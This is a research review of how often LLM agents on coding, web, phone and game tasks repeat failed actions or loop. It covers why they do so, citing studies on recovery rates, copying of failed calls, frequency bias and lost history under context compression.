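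Visible signs of an error appeared in 74 percent of successful runs and 72 percent of failed ones. Agents responded to at least one such sign in 92 percent of the successes, but in only 37 percent of the failures did they respond before the run became unrecoverable. This gap probably exaggerates the difference in how well agents used feedback. Failed runs became unrecoverable a median of one step after the decisive error, and the first visible sign usually appeared even later. Successful runs have no such cut-off, so agents have the whole run to respond.

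### A catalogue of 6,967 mistakes

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers more types of work. Its 2,518 runs include 1,851 from Terminal-Bench, 565 from SWE-bench and 102 from BixBench, a set of biological data-analysis tasks. The agents used Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models. People located 6,967 mistakes, which Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted into 78 types within ten families.

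Agents solved the task after their first mistake in 30.5 percent of runs, and in 38.5 percent they never noticed the mistake. On SWE-bench, agents often missed their own errors but recovered because feedback from the environment exposed them. Agents on Terminal-Bench noticed their errors more readily but still got stuck. Noticing a failure is therefore not enough for an adaptive retry, as Grok-4.20's AGNI runs also showed.

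Agents were about 11 to 14 times as likely to make an error after a wrong step as after a correct one. This ratio doesn't measure how much agents repeat themselves, because two wrong steps in a row can be different mistakes. Some runs also contain many mistakes and others hardly any, so the ratio would exceed one even if errors never caused further errors.

The definition of a mistake excludes much of the repetition that other studies count. A step is a mistake only if the agent commits to a decision that the available evidence does not support and that leads away from any solution. Reading a file doesn't count, so an agent could open the same file twenty times without adding a mistake to the catalogue, although those steps would be a long repetitive sequence under the rule in *SWE-smith*.

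The most detailed labels are also unreliable. Rahman and colleagues measured how well Gemini 3.1 Pro's labels agreed with those of a second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Kappa was 0.66 for the family of a mistake but only 0.30 for its exact type. The share of mistakes assigned to one narrow type, such as failing to stop or failing to adapt, would therefore depend heavily on which model did the labeling. The recovery rate is more trustworthy because it depends only on the human labels and the final result of the task.

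### Are failed runs longer because agents thrash?

A common explanation for long failed runs is that the agent thrashes, meaning it keeps trying things without making progress. This is right only if failed runs are longer than successful ones and repetition accounts for the extra steps.

In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) compared successful and failed runs by OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus on SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. They expected failed runs to be longer because agents get stuck. Failed runs were longer in every comparison, from 12.6 percent longer for SWE-agent on Lite to 82.5 percent longer for OpenHands on Verified.

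Some of the examples do fit the explanation. On one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the bug was in polynomial division, but Prometheus attributed it to the handling of symbols. Its first change caused new errors. The agent added more code to deal with them and went through several more rounds without revisiting its original diagnosis.

However, Majgaonkar and colleagues did not control for task difficulty. Hard tasks take more steps even when agents solve them, and agents are more likely to fail them. Failed runs could therefore be longer on average without any thrashing.

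Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, compared the lengths of failed and successful runs, using 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. All 19 agents had longer failed runs than successful ones, by between 14.0 and 111.9 percent. The result reversed when they compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. In that comparison, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and the successful runs were longer on 63 percent of the tasks.

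The comparison behind this reversal removes the effect of task difficulty but introduces differences between agents. Suppose a thorough agent takes 40 steps when it succeeds and 50 when it fails, while a hasty agent takes 20 and 25. On a task that only the thorough agent solves, the successful run has 40 steps and the failed run has 25, so the successful run is longer even though each agent takes more steps when it fails. Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run per agent on each task, so they could not compare an agent's successes and failures on the same task. Repeated runs would make that comparison possible.

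Failed runs can also be longer because an agent that solves its task can stop at once, while one that hasn't may continue until it reaches a limit. RepairAgent had a limit of 40 steps, and according to Bouzenia and Pradel, its failed runs averaged 40 steps while its successful runs averaged 22. Run length alone doesn't show whether an agent repeated one idea forty times or tried forty different, sensible ones.

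Runs of similar length can contain very different amounts of repetition. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe a one-line bug in Django, a web framework, that two models tried to fix in the same harness. Claude 4 Sonnet solved the task in 37 actions with one edit to the source code, while GPT-4 took 36 actions, produced 28 syntax errors and failed. On another task, two agents each took 32 steps. The Kimi K2 agent read the code first and went through a series of failed patches before finding one that worked, while the GPT-4 agent started patching straight away and never got out of a cycle of patches and errors.

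Studies that examined individual steps found some repetition. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, 29 percent of the steps taken after a run became unrecoverable repeated the same approach. SWE-agent-LM-32B often repeated itself at length until it reached its step limit. Repetition therefore lengthens some failed runs, but a long run is poor evidence of repetition. A monitor that stopped every long run would also stop some agents that were about to succeed.

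### Which figures apply to current models

The highest rates come from old or small models. The figures for failed edits and METR's 39 percent came from GPT-4 Turbo, and the rate of more than 25 percent in *SWE-smith* came from a 32-billion-parameter model. RepairAgent, which repeated actions most often of the three agents in Bouzenia and Pradel's study, used GPT-3.5. Zhao and colleagues tested seven of the leading models of 2025. The newest models in Mehtiyev and Assunção's study, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, were also among the leading models that year. Rahman and colleagues' main figures combine many models, so they don't show rates for individual models.

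The most direct figure for 2026 frontier models still comes from AGNI's altered tasks, where 9.8 percent of GPT-5.5's runs contained a retry. No comparable figure exists for such models on unaltered coding tasks.

The older studies suggest that exact repeats become rarer as models improve. In METR's comparison and in *SWE-smith*, the stronger model had a much lower rate of exact repeats, although neither study held everything else constant. There is less evidence that varied retries are also becoming rarer. In *K2-Horizon*, the share of runs with interrupt loops hardly changed between two versions of a model, even though exact repeats inside those loops almost vanished. A drop in identical commands may therefore mean only that agents have started to vary their failed attempts.

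## How often web, phone and game agents repeat themselves

A failed terminal command usually returns an error message, but a click on a web page may change nothing, and the agent has to guess why. The button may be disabled, the page may still be loading, or the click may have narrowly missed its target. Clicking again is useless if the button is disabled, but may work once the page has loaded or if the agent corrects its aim.

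Graphical tasks also involve a lot of harmless repetition. An agent may scroll down several times to read a long page, or press the same arrow six times to move a calendar from March to September. In a graphical interface, a count of identical actions is therefore weaker evidence that the agent is stuck than it would be in a terminal.

### Expert labels for web agents

People who read a run can usually tell whether an agent is stuck or just repeating a useful action such as scrolling. For *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs on 351 tasks from five web benchmarks. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL, all older models now. A team of six experts recorded whether the agent in each run achieved its goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got into a repetition cycle, where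 it repeats a sequence of actions without making progress, such as clicking a disabled button again and again.

The paper prints no repetition rates, but its other results determine them for each benchmark, though not for each model. Lù and colleagues report what share of the looping runs each of several automatic judges found. On AssistantBench, for example, all these shares are multiples of 2 percent, which fits 50 looping runs. The same method gives the following rates for the 1,106 runs on which they tested the judges:

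| Benchmark | Type of task | Runs | With a cycle | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | Basic tasks in workplace software | 64 | 34% | 58% |
| WebArena | Shop, forum, code hosting and similar sites | 310 | 37% | 38% |
| VisualWebArena | Web tasks that depend on images | 276 | 46% | 29% |
| AssistantBench | Research on real websites | 108 | 46% | 7% |
| WorkArena++ | Longer tasks in workplace software | 348 | 78% | 15% |
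| All | | 1,106 | 53% | 27% |

Cycles were generally more common on benchmarks where agents succeeded less often, but not always. Agents did worst on AssistantBench, yet they looped much less there than on WorkArena++.

The totals also limit how many of the failed runs can have contained a cycle. On WorkArena++, 272 runs contained a cycle and 296 runs failed. Between 74 and 92 percent of the failed runs therefore contained a cycle, depending on how many of the 52 successful runs also did. On WebArena, at least 40 percent of the failed runs had no cycle.

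The setup may have encouraged repetition because the agents' input left out their earlier reasoning and the log of past errors. An agent could therefore lose track of why it had rejected an action. The reliability of the repetition labels is unknown, because Lù and colleagues measured agreement between annotators only on the success labels.

The rates would have been very different if a language model had judged the runs instead of the experts. GPT-4o, given the agent's actions and reasoning and a text description of the final page, identified 96.9 percent of the looping runs, but the experts found no cycle in about a fifth of the runs it flagged. Its overall rate would have been 64 percent, compared with the experts' 53 percent. GPT-4o mini, given a screenshot instead of the text description, identified only 18.5 percent of the looping runs, and its overall rate would have been 11 percent.

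### Counting repeats in WebArena

Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, counted the repeated actions of two agents based on GPT-4o mini on all 812 WebArena tasks. One chose each action after looking at the current page, while the other first wrote a complete plan and saw it again at every step. On average, 21 percent of the step-by-step agent's actions in a task were repeats, compared with 19 percent for the planning agent.

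The true figures may be lower. Shahnovsky and Dror define a repeat as an action identical to the previous one, but in their worked example an agent clicks the same filter twice and they count both clicks. If they counted this way throughout and all repeats came in pairs, only about 10 percent of the actions repeated the one before. A language model did the counting, which may also have introduced errors.

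However, the harness limited repetition by stopping a run if the agent repeated an action more than three times on the same observation or produced three invalid actions in a row. An agent that would otherwise have clicked an unresponsive button 25 times could add only a few repeats to the count.

Some repeats had little to do with the agent's view of the task. In one run, the agent asked to scroll down in a format the harness did not accept, so nothing happened. In others, a valid action failed at first but worked after one or two retries. The count doesn't separate these useful retries from those that continued until the harness stopped the run.

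The study is also poor evidence of how repetition affects success. It reports overall success rates of 38.4 and 36.3 percent for the two agents, but no rate above 13 percent for either agent on any type of site. An overall rate can't exceed the highest rate for any site type, so some of these figures must be wrong or measure something else.

### False alarms on phones

The phone benchmark *iOSWorld* has 133 tasks that run on a simulated iPhone, with a limit of 50 steps. In one input mode, the agent receives a screenshot and a list of the elements on the screen, with their names and positions. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, an open model, failed 119 tasks in this mode. In 60 of those failures, a simple loop detector found at least three identical actions in a row.

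Many of these loops were obvious. In one task, the agent had to set an alarm for 6:45 a.m. and label it "Gym". It reached the right screen by step 5, then made the same downward swipe on the time picker 38 times in a row and never set the time or the label. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both solved this task in 25 steps.

The researchers sorted the 422 failures of the five stronger models they tested by how the runs ended. They did not apply the detector to these models because it flagged too many harmless scrolls and taps that were close together. In 51 percent of the failures, the agent used all 50 steps. Such a run may contain a loop, but the agent may also have been working steadily when it ran out of steps. Opus 4.6, for example, found a user's ride receipts and bank transactions and reached the limit while copying the data into a spreadsheet.

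Two taps close together are often a sensible retry. When the models had only screenshots, four of the five followed 10 to 12 percent of their taps with another tap within 60 pixels. *iOSWorld* treats each pair as a miss and a retry, although some may have been deliberate, such as pressing a plus sign twice. The rate fell to about zero when agents could select an element by its identifier, so much of this repetition came from poor aim. A second tap in a slightly different place is an adaptive retry if the agent has realised that it missed.

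Loops are harder to identify in the stronger models. Qwen's 38 swipes are clearly a loop, but three similar taps by a frontier model might be a loop, a correction or normal use of the app. Half of Qwen's failures contained loops, but there is no equivalent rate for the other models to compare this with.

### Loop ratios by model and environment

A detector can avoid many false alarms by checking whether the actions changed anything. *TIDE* (2026) defines a cycle as a sequence of actions that returns the environment to an earlier state, or a single action that leaves it unchanged. The first pass through a cycle does not count as a loop, because the agent may learn something from it, but the actions in an immediate repeat of the same cycle do. The loop ratio is the share of all actions that are part of loops.

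For example, if a web agent clicks a button that does nothing three times, the second and third clicks count as repeats. If it opens the wrong page, goes back and opens a different one, none of those actions count.

The paper applied this measure to 17 models in five text environments: BlocksWorld (rearranging stacks of blocks), FrozenLake (crossing a grid while avoiding holes), Sudoku, ALFWorld (household tasks) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The table shows loop ratios in percent for some of the models.

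| Model | BlocksWorld | FrozenLake | Sudoku | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 15.8 | 32.0 | 22.5 | 0.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 1.0 | 37.7 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 5.4 | 14.7 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4 9B | 7.6 | 16.7 | 9.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| GLM-4 32B | 1.2 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Larger models usually looped less. *TIDE* calls this pattern consistent within model families, but in FrozenLake the larger Qwen3 and Llama models looped more than the smaller ones. Two of the strongest models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had loop ratios of at most 0.2 percent in every environment. Loop ratios also depended heavily on the environment, and Qwen3 4B's was more than a hundred times as high in WebShop as in ALFWorld.

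Agents do repeat themselves in ALFWorld, despite the near-zero figures. *TIDE* ignores a repeat if the agent does something else in between, whereas Chen and colleagues used a different detector and found loops in more than half of Qwen3-8B's ALFWorld runs.

*TIDE* also concludes that a low loop ratio is necessary for an agent to improve efficiently as it interacts with its environment. Four models tended to do worse on the FrozenLake tasks where they looped more. But when Qwen3 4B reasoned before acting in BlocksWorld, its loop ratio rose from 15.8 to 28.5 percent while its success rate rose from 40 to 77 percent. One possible reason is that solved games end early, so the few games where the agent is stuck can make up a larger share of all actions.

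Agents looped more on screen tasks than on text tasks, even when they ran on some large models. The paper measured loops in existing records from AndroidWorld (phone tasks), OSWorld (desktop tasks) and WindowsAgentArena (Windows tasks). Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, had a loop ratio of 32.6 percent on AndroidWorld and 19.1 percent on WindowsAgentArena. The UI-TARS models, which are made for operating screens, had ratios of 44.8 percent (7B) and 16.9 percent (72B) on AndroidWorld. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looped in 1.4 percent of its actions on OSWorld but in 21.6 percent on WindowsAgentArena, where it solved almost no tasks.

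These figures are less precise than the ones for text. In the text environments, *TIDE* treats two states as the same if their descriptions match exactly. For screenshots, it uses an image model to convert each one to a list of numbers, and treats two screenshots as the same if their lists are at least 99.9 percent similar. A small but important change, such as a newly ticked box, might not lower the similarity below that threshold. The method also requires actions to match exactly, so it misses an agent that keeps clicking an unresponsive button at slightly different points.

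Clicks made up about half of the looped actions on OSWorld for most of the models, and 31 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to the paper, this suggests that agents have trouble hitting the right element, which would fit the repeated taps in *iOSWorld*. But clicks are among the most common actions on a screen, so their large share of looped actions is weak evidence by itself.

### Getting out of a loop

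*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens after an agent gets stuck, which a loop rate does not show. It used a game where a model has 30 steps to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. At each step, the model sees the titles of the current page and the target, up to 50 links, and an ordered list of all the pages it has visited. The shortest route takes 3 or 4 links in an easy game, 5 or 6 in a medium one and 7 or 8 in a hard one.

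Ziomek and colleagues count a game as having a loop if the model visits any page more than once. This rule is much looser than *TIDE*'s, and it counts returning to a well-connected page to try another link, even though that may be the best move. They therefore also report a recovery rate, the share of games with a loop that the model still wins.

In one easy game, Gemini 3 Pro returned to the same page twice, repeating its earlier choice the first time and changing it the second. It had to get from "Luminogram" to "Ionides", the name of a family of art collectors in London. At step 9 it was on the page "Parthenon" and chose "Athens", expecting a route to the British Museum. At step 15 it was back on "Parthenon" and chose "Athens" again for the same reason. At step 26 it returned again, recognised the loop, chose "Ephesus" and won the game.

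In a hard game whose target was Rojhuwas, a village in India, the same model never recovered. It predicted that the page on Bawal, the local administrative area, would list the village, but found no such link. It then alternated between "Bawal" and "Rewari", the page for the district's main town, for most of the remaining steps.

MIRAGE-Bench, the test by Zhang, Sun and colleagues that freezes runs just before a likely mistake, treats such repetition as a kind of hallucination in which an action is unfaithful to the interaction history. The agent acts as if it had never made an attempt that is in its record. This description fits the Wikipedia game well because the model's input always includes the list of visited pages.

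Models often notice the repetition. Ziomek and colleagues read 18 games played by Gemini 3 and 18 by Claude Opus 4.5. In nearly all the games with loops, the model had written that it was back on an earlier page, but it often kept moving between the same pages.

### What the recovery rate adds

Let L be the share of games with a loop, R the recovery rate, and N the success rate in games without a loop. The overall success rate is then

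S = (1 − L)N + LR.

In this game N is close to 1. A model that never returns to a page can fail only by visiting new pages until its steps run out, which rarely happens. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, won every hard game in which it did not loop. With N = 1 the formula becomes S = 1 − L(1 − R), and it comes close to the reported success rates:

| Model and difficulty | Looped | Recovered | Success by the formula | Actual success |
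|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, easy | 13% | 62% | 95% | 95% |
| Kimi K2, medium | 73% | 29% | 48% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, medium | 73% | 17% | 39% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, hard | 86% | 10% | 23% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, hard | 92% | 12% | 19% | 18% |

The paper gives two recovery rates for Opus 4.5 on hard games, 1 percent in one passage and 12 percent in another. Only the 12 percent figure fits the model's success rate, because a 1 percent recovery rate would imply a success rate of about 9 percent.

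The formula also helps explain a result from Ziomek and colleagues, who found that across models, success was 1.02 percentage points lower for each additional percentage point of games with loops. They present this as strong evidence that models fail to replan. But if nearly every failed game contains a loop and few models recover, success has to fall by about one point for each extra point of looping. A model that wins quickly also has less time to return to a page. The correlation therefore does not show that loops cause the failures.

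Models that loop equally often can recover at different rates. Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B each looped in 73 percent of medium games, or about 110 of 150. Kimi recovered in about 32 of those games and Llama in about 19. This gap is large enough to account for Kimi's 6-point lead in overall success, though with so few games some of it may be chance.

As the games got harder, Gemini 3 Pro looped more and recovered less, and both changes lowered its score. It looped in 86 percent of the hard games, recovered in 10 percent of those, and won 23 percent of hard games overall. If it had looped as rarely as it did on easy games, it would have won about 88 percent. If it had instead kept only its easy-game recovery rate of 62 percent, it would have won about 67 percent.

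The model had less room for mistakes on hard games, so its lower recovery rate there does not prove that it became less likely to change its plan. In the game that began with "Luminogram", Gemini broke out of its loop at step 26 and still had time to win because the target was close. With a target seven or eight links away, the same change would often have come too late. Lack of time is not the whole explanation, though, since some models kept returning to the same pages. On hard games, Kimi K2 visited its most-visited page 6.2 times on average, and GPT-5 Nano visited its own 7.1 times.

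Recovery rates can also make a strong model look worse than it is. A model that rarely loops may loop only in the hardest games, where any model would struggle to recover, while a weaker model also loops in games where recovery is easy. The comparison between Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B is more convincing because they looped equally often, although not necessarily in the same games. A fairer test would start every model from the same looping history, as MIRAGE-Bench does, but let each model play to the end instead of judging only its next action.

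## Why models repeat an action that has just failed

When a test run fails, the model's next input normally contains both the command and the error. The error is evidence against running the same command again, but language models also tend to reproduce text from their input, so the record of a failure could make a repeat more likely. If context compression has removed that record, an agent may repeat an action because nothing in its input shows that it has already tried it. Some models also increasingly choose whichever action is most frequent in their history, and an agent's choices can narrow long before a loop starts.

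More than one of these explanations can be true at once, but they require different remedies. An agent needs less of its history in its context if it is copying its failures, and more if it has lost track of them.

### Copying the failed call

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how recording a failure changes the chance that a model writes the same action again. Let C be the model's input before the action, a the action that fails and o the error message. The corrective gain is the fall in the log-probability of a once its failure is on record:

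G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o).

The gain is positive when the record made the failed action less likely and negative when the record made it more likely. The gain is in nats, and a change of one nat multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.7.

The record does two things at once. It puts the text of the action into the input, and it reports that the action failed. To separate these effects, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral reply n, which acknowledges the call without giving a result:

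copying term = log π(a | C, a, n) − log π(a | C)

meaning term = log π(a | C, a, o) − log π(a | C, a, n)

The two terms add up to −G. In a model that makes good use of errors, the meaning term should be strongly negative and outweigh the copying term.

The main test used a simulated office with twelve tools for tasks such as finding contacts and writing files. Gumaan made the failing calls by breaking correct ones in fixed ways, such as changing "find_contact" to "find_contacts", so every model faced the same kinds of error. The repeat probability in the table is the chance of the failed call among four candidates: the failed call, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The next column gives the share of cases in which the model would repeat the failed call word for word under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next piece of text. Before the failure, this share was zero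 for every model.

| Model | Repeat probability, before / after | Exact repeats after | Copying term | Meaning term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 0.14 / 0.88 | 43% | 21.7 | 2.2 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 0.12 / 0.75 | 41% | 16.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.01 / 0.60 | 3% | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.01 / 0.30 | 0% | 18.3 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 / 0.25 | 0% | 9.4 | 3.3 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.05 / 0.48 | 27% | 11.7 | 2.2 |
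| Average | 0.06 / 0.54 | 19% | 14.5 | 2.8 |

The gain was negative for all six models and averaged −17.4 nats, or about one nat per token (a word or part of a word) in the action. The presence of the failed call's text accounted for 83 percent of the effect. Copying also made the correct call more likely, since it shares most of its text with the failed one, but only by 4.3 nats.

The average for exact repeats combines very different results across models. The three SmolLM2 models produced nearly all of the exact repeats, and two of the other models produced none. The record also made the failed call more likely in these two models, but not enough to make it the most likely call.

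Gumaan ran a second test with three of the models, using small Python programs and real error messages from the interpreter. The gain per token was again about −1 nat. This time the errors pushed the models slightly away from the faulty program, but the copying term was typically about 61 times as large.

Gumaan's results show that the text of a failed call makes these models more likely to repeat it, but they only partly support the conclusion that the fault lies in the harness and not in the models' grasp of the errors. A model that understood the error would also have a large negative meaning term to counteract this effect. On tool calls, the term was slightly positive. Gumaan also compared the error with a message that the same call had succeeded, and the two had almost the same effect. On average, the failure message made a repeat 0.8 nats more likely than the success message did. These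 models therefore seem to have made little use of the feedback, so almost nothing counteracted the copying.

Experiments that changed the record also suggest that the text of the failed call causes the repeat. Shortening the error, adding a hint about the right argument, and instructing the model not to repeat failed calls made no clear difference. A repeat became 0.7 nats more likely when the error message quoted the failed call. Compared with a single failure, two copies of the same failure in the record made a repeat 3.3 nats more likely, and three copies made it 4.0 nats more likely. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76 percent of the effect. In a separate check, the words "attempt 1 failed" worked at least as well as the full description, so the benefit came from removing the call's text.

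All six models are very small by current standards. Within each family, the larger model had the milder gain, and a straight line fitted to the results against the logarithm of model size reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters. Gumaan reports this figure but rejects it. It is 22 times the size of the largest model tested, and leaving out one model at a time gives values between 20 and 79 billion. The line also cannot predict whether, in a larger model, copying would continue to weaken or the meaning of the error would begin to matter more. So far, only the copying term has shrunk with size.

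### Drifting towards the most frequent action

The growing effect of a second and third failure suggests that each repetition makes another more likely. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using three sizes of Gemma 2, an older open model. The model chose among ten buttons, each with a reward that varied randomly around its own average. The researchers wrote histories of random choices, repeated the last choice up to 100 more times, and then asked the model for its next choice.

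The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96 percent of the time, even when that button's reward was low. The model became more certain the more often a button appeared. Schmied and colleagues call this frequency bias. The 27-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button only 14 percent of the time, close to the 10 percent expected from random choice, and became less certain as repetitions increased.

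The larger model had a different weakness, which the paper calls greediness. It kept choosing the best button it had tried so far and left others untested. In 50-step games, it tried about 65 percent of the buttons when there were ten and 45 percent when there were twenty. Greediness could keep an agent using a tool that used to work, as in the AGNI task where agents kept launching a server with nohup after it had been blocked. Greediness alone would not make an agent rerun a command that has only ever failed.

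The 27-billion-parameter model often chose greedily even after working out what a better strategy recommended. Schmied and colleagues asked it to apply a standard rule that gives a bonus to seldom-tried options. It correctly identified the button the rule favoured in 87 percent of cases. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21 percent of the time and the best button it had already tried 58 percent of the time.

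The researchers then trained the smaller models with reinforcement learning, using rewards from these games. When the history contained at most ten repetitions, the share of choices going to the most frequent button fell from 70 to 35 percent, while the share going to buttons that were neither the most frequent nor the best so far rose from 8 to 35 percent. The bias remained high when the history contained many repetitions, as it does for an agent already deep in a loop.

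Schmied and colleagues suggest that frequency bias comes from pre-training, because models trained to imitate recorded behaviour similarly tend to copy their own last action. The improvement after reinforcement learning is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. As in the planet game described earlier, the feedback in their experiments is much noisier than most error messages.

### Losing the record of earlier actions

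An agent can also repeat an action for the opposite reason, because the earlier action is missing from its input. Chen and colleagues measured this on the CodeGym tasks, using a strict definition that counts a repeated call only if it returns the same observation. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 percent of runs when it had its full history. This rose to 57.3 percent when the harness summarised the history each time it passed 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7 percent when the limit was 2,048 tokens.

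To test whether missing records caused the repeats, the researchers rebuilt 300 histories from 253 tasks, each ending just before the agent chose an action. One version of each history kept the latest completed call and its result, and the other removed them. Qwen3-8B, sampled eight times on each version, immediately repeated the call 3.3 percent of the time with the record and 48.8 percent without it. The experiment did not measure how often records go missing. The harness always kept the six most recent messages, so normal compression would usually have left the latest call in place.

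The effect of compression varied between models. In the table, the Qwen and Llama figures cover all runs, with summaries at 4,096 tokens. The Gemini figures cover only tasks long enough to trigger compression, which began at 1,400 tokens.

| Model | Looped with full history | Looped with compression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
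| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 61.9% |

Llama looped just as often with its full history, so lost records cannot explain its loops. Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate nearly doubled when its history was limited, which suggests that losing records can make capable models loop too. But these limits are far tighter than those of most working agents. A coding agent that compresses its history once every several hours would lose records much less often.

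Models also repeat calls that are still in their input. When the harness compressed Qwen3-8B's history, 25.2 percent of runs repeated a call that was still in the input, not far below the 29.0 percent that did so with full history. Most of the increase in looping under compression therefore came from calls that the harness had summarised. Yet summaries designed to preserve a list of past actions did not help much, and the model still looped in 52.0 to 62.7 percent of runs. Chen and colleagues take this as a reason to train the model itself on examples of its own loops.

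A visible record of a call may fail to stop a model from repeating it partly because the record's influence fades. For 150 points where Qwen3-8B had looped, the researchers sampled the model's next action at different moments in the same run. Right after running the call, the model chose it again 4.9 percent of the time. At the point where the loop had occurred, with more history in between, it did so 16.5 percent of the time. Removing the record at that point raised the rate to 53.3 percent.

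The record reduced repetition much less at 80 other points than at the looping points. At these 80 points, the same call had earlier returned a different result, so checking again made sense. The model repeated the call in 51.7 percent of samples with the record and 64.8 percent without it, so it was not simply avoiding every call in its history.

The record of a call raised the chance of a repeat in Gumaan's test but lowered it in Chen and colleagues' test. Model size may explain part of the difference, but the choice of actions also matters. Gumaan planted errors that the models would have made with an average probability of only 0.06, so the record could not lower that probability much. Chen and colleagues used calls that the agent had chosen itself. Before Qwen3-8B had run the call at a looping point for the first time, it chose that call in 73.7 percent of samples, so the probability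 could fall much further.

Many of the repeated calls in CodeGym had succeeded the first time, so a record of the result removes the need to repeat them. A record of a failed call still leaves the agent without the result it needed. The figures of 3.3 and 48.8 percent are therefore strong evidence that missing records cause redundant calls, but weaker evidence about why agents repeat failed ones.

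More history does not always help an agent. *TIDE*, the study that measured loop ratios in games and a web shop, also ran its agents without any memory of earlier steps. In FrozenLake, where an agent can plan a route without feedback, several models did better without this memory on a measure of how quickly and how often they solved tasks. This result does not establish that they also looped less.

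### Narrowing before a loop begins

Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, looked for signs of a loop before the first repeat. They tracked the entropy of the agent's actions, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible choices:

H = −Σ p log p.

The entropy is 0.69 nats when two actions are equally likely, and 0.06 when one has a probability of 99 percent and the other 1 percent. In agents that later looped, entropy gradually fell below the level of non-looping runs, and the decline started tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition did. Duan and colleagues used a standard statistical test to compare the latest stretch of each run with non-looping runs, which gave them a warning signal while the agent was still working.

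Falling entropy can be a warning sign that an agent is stuck without being the cause. When an agent has little left to try, its history may fill with similar commands. Frequency bias would then make its next action more predictable, lowering entropy even if something else had caused the agent to get stuck. An agent doing routine work can also be highly predictable.

Changing the agent's behaviour gives better evidence. Duan and colleagues tried raising the temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, and summarising the history.

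| Model | Loop rate without a response | With adaptive temperature | With a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Both responses helped, but most of the loops remained, so narrow choices can only partly explain them. The benefit also depends on the setting, because randomness does little for an agent that lacks a record of its earlier actions. When Chen and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's temperature from zero to 0.7 under compression, its loop rate rose from 57.3 to 63.3 percent.

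Summaries also had opposite effects in the two studies. Chen and colleagues' harness shortened the history whenever it passed a small fixed limit, so it could discard useful records even when a run was going well. Duan and colleagues use summaries to help an agent at risk of looping, whose history may already be full of similar actions.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why a model would prefer a choice that leads nowhere. The researchers gave open models problems from AIME, a school mathematics contest, and counted a response as looping when the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times in the model's reasoning. At temperature zero, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76 percent of its responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37 percent. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained to imitate the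 larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30 percent of responses, while QwQ-32B looped in 4 percent. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on hard problems (51 percent) than on easy ones (13 percent).

Pipis and colleagues attribute much of this repetition to imperfect learning. Suppose each step in the training examples makes progress with probability 1 − p and returns to an earlier point with probability p. The correct step forward depends on the problem, and a weak model may be unable to tell which of n possible steps it is. The model then divides the probability of progress among them, so each gets (1 − p)/n, while the step back, which is easy to learn, keeps its full probability p. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, each step forward gets 0.14 and the step back gets 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore chooses the step back every time, even though the examples made progress 70 percent of the time. The researchers trained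 small models on a path-finding task with these proportions, and the models repeatedly returned to the start.

The same reasoning may apply to agents. Rerunning the tests takes the same easy command in every project, while the right repair is different each time. An agent that cannot tell which of several repairs is right may therefore give more probability to another test run than to any single repair.

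The paper also describes a loop in which the model does try to make progress. While counting eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started again, only to repeat the same mistake and contradiction several times. The paper attributes such loops to small errors that recur whenever the model returns to a similar decision. Once text has begun to repeat, the model also becomes more confident in continuing the repetition.

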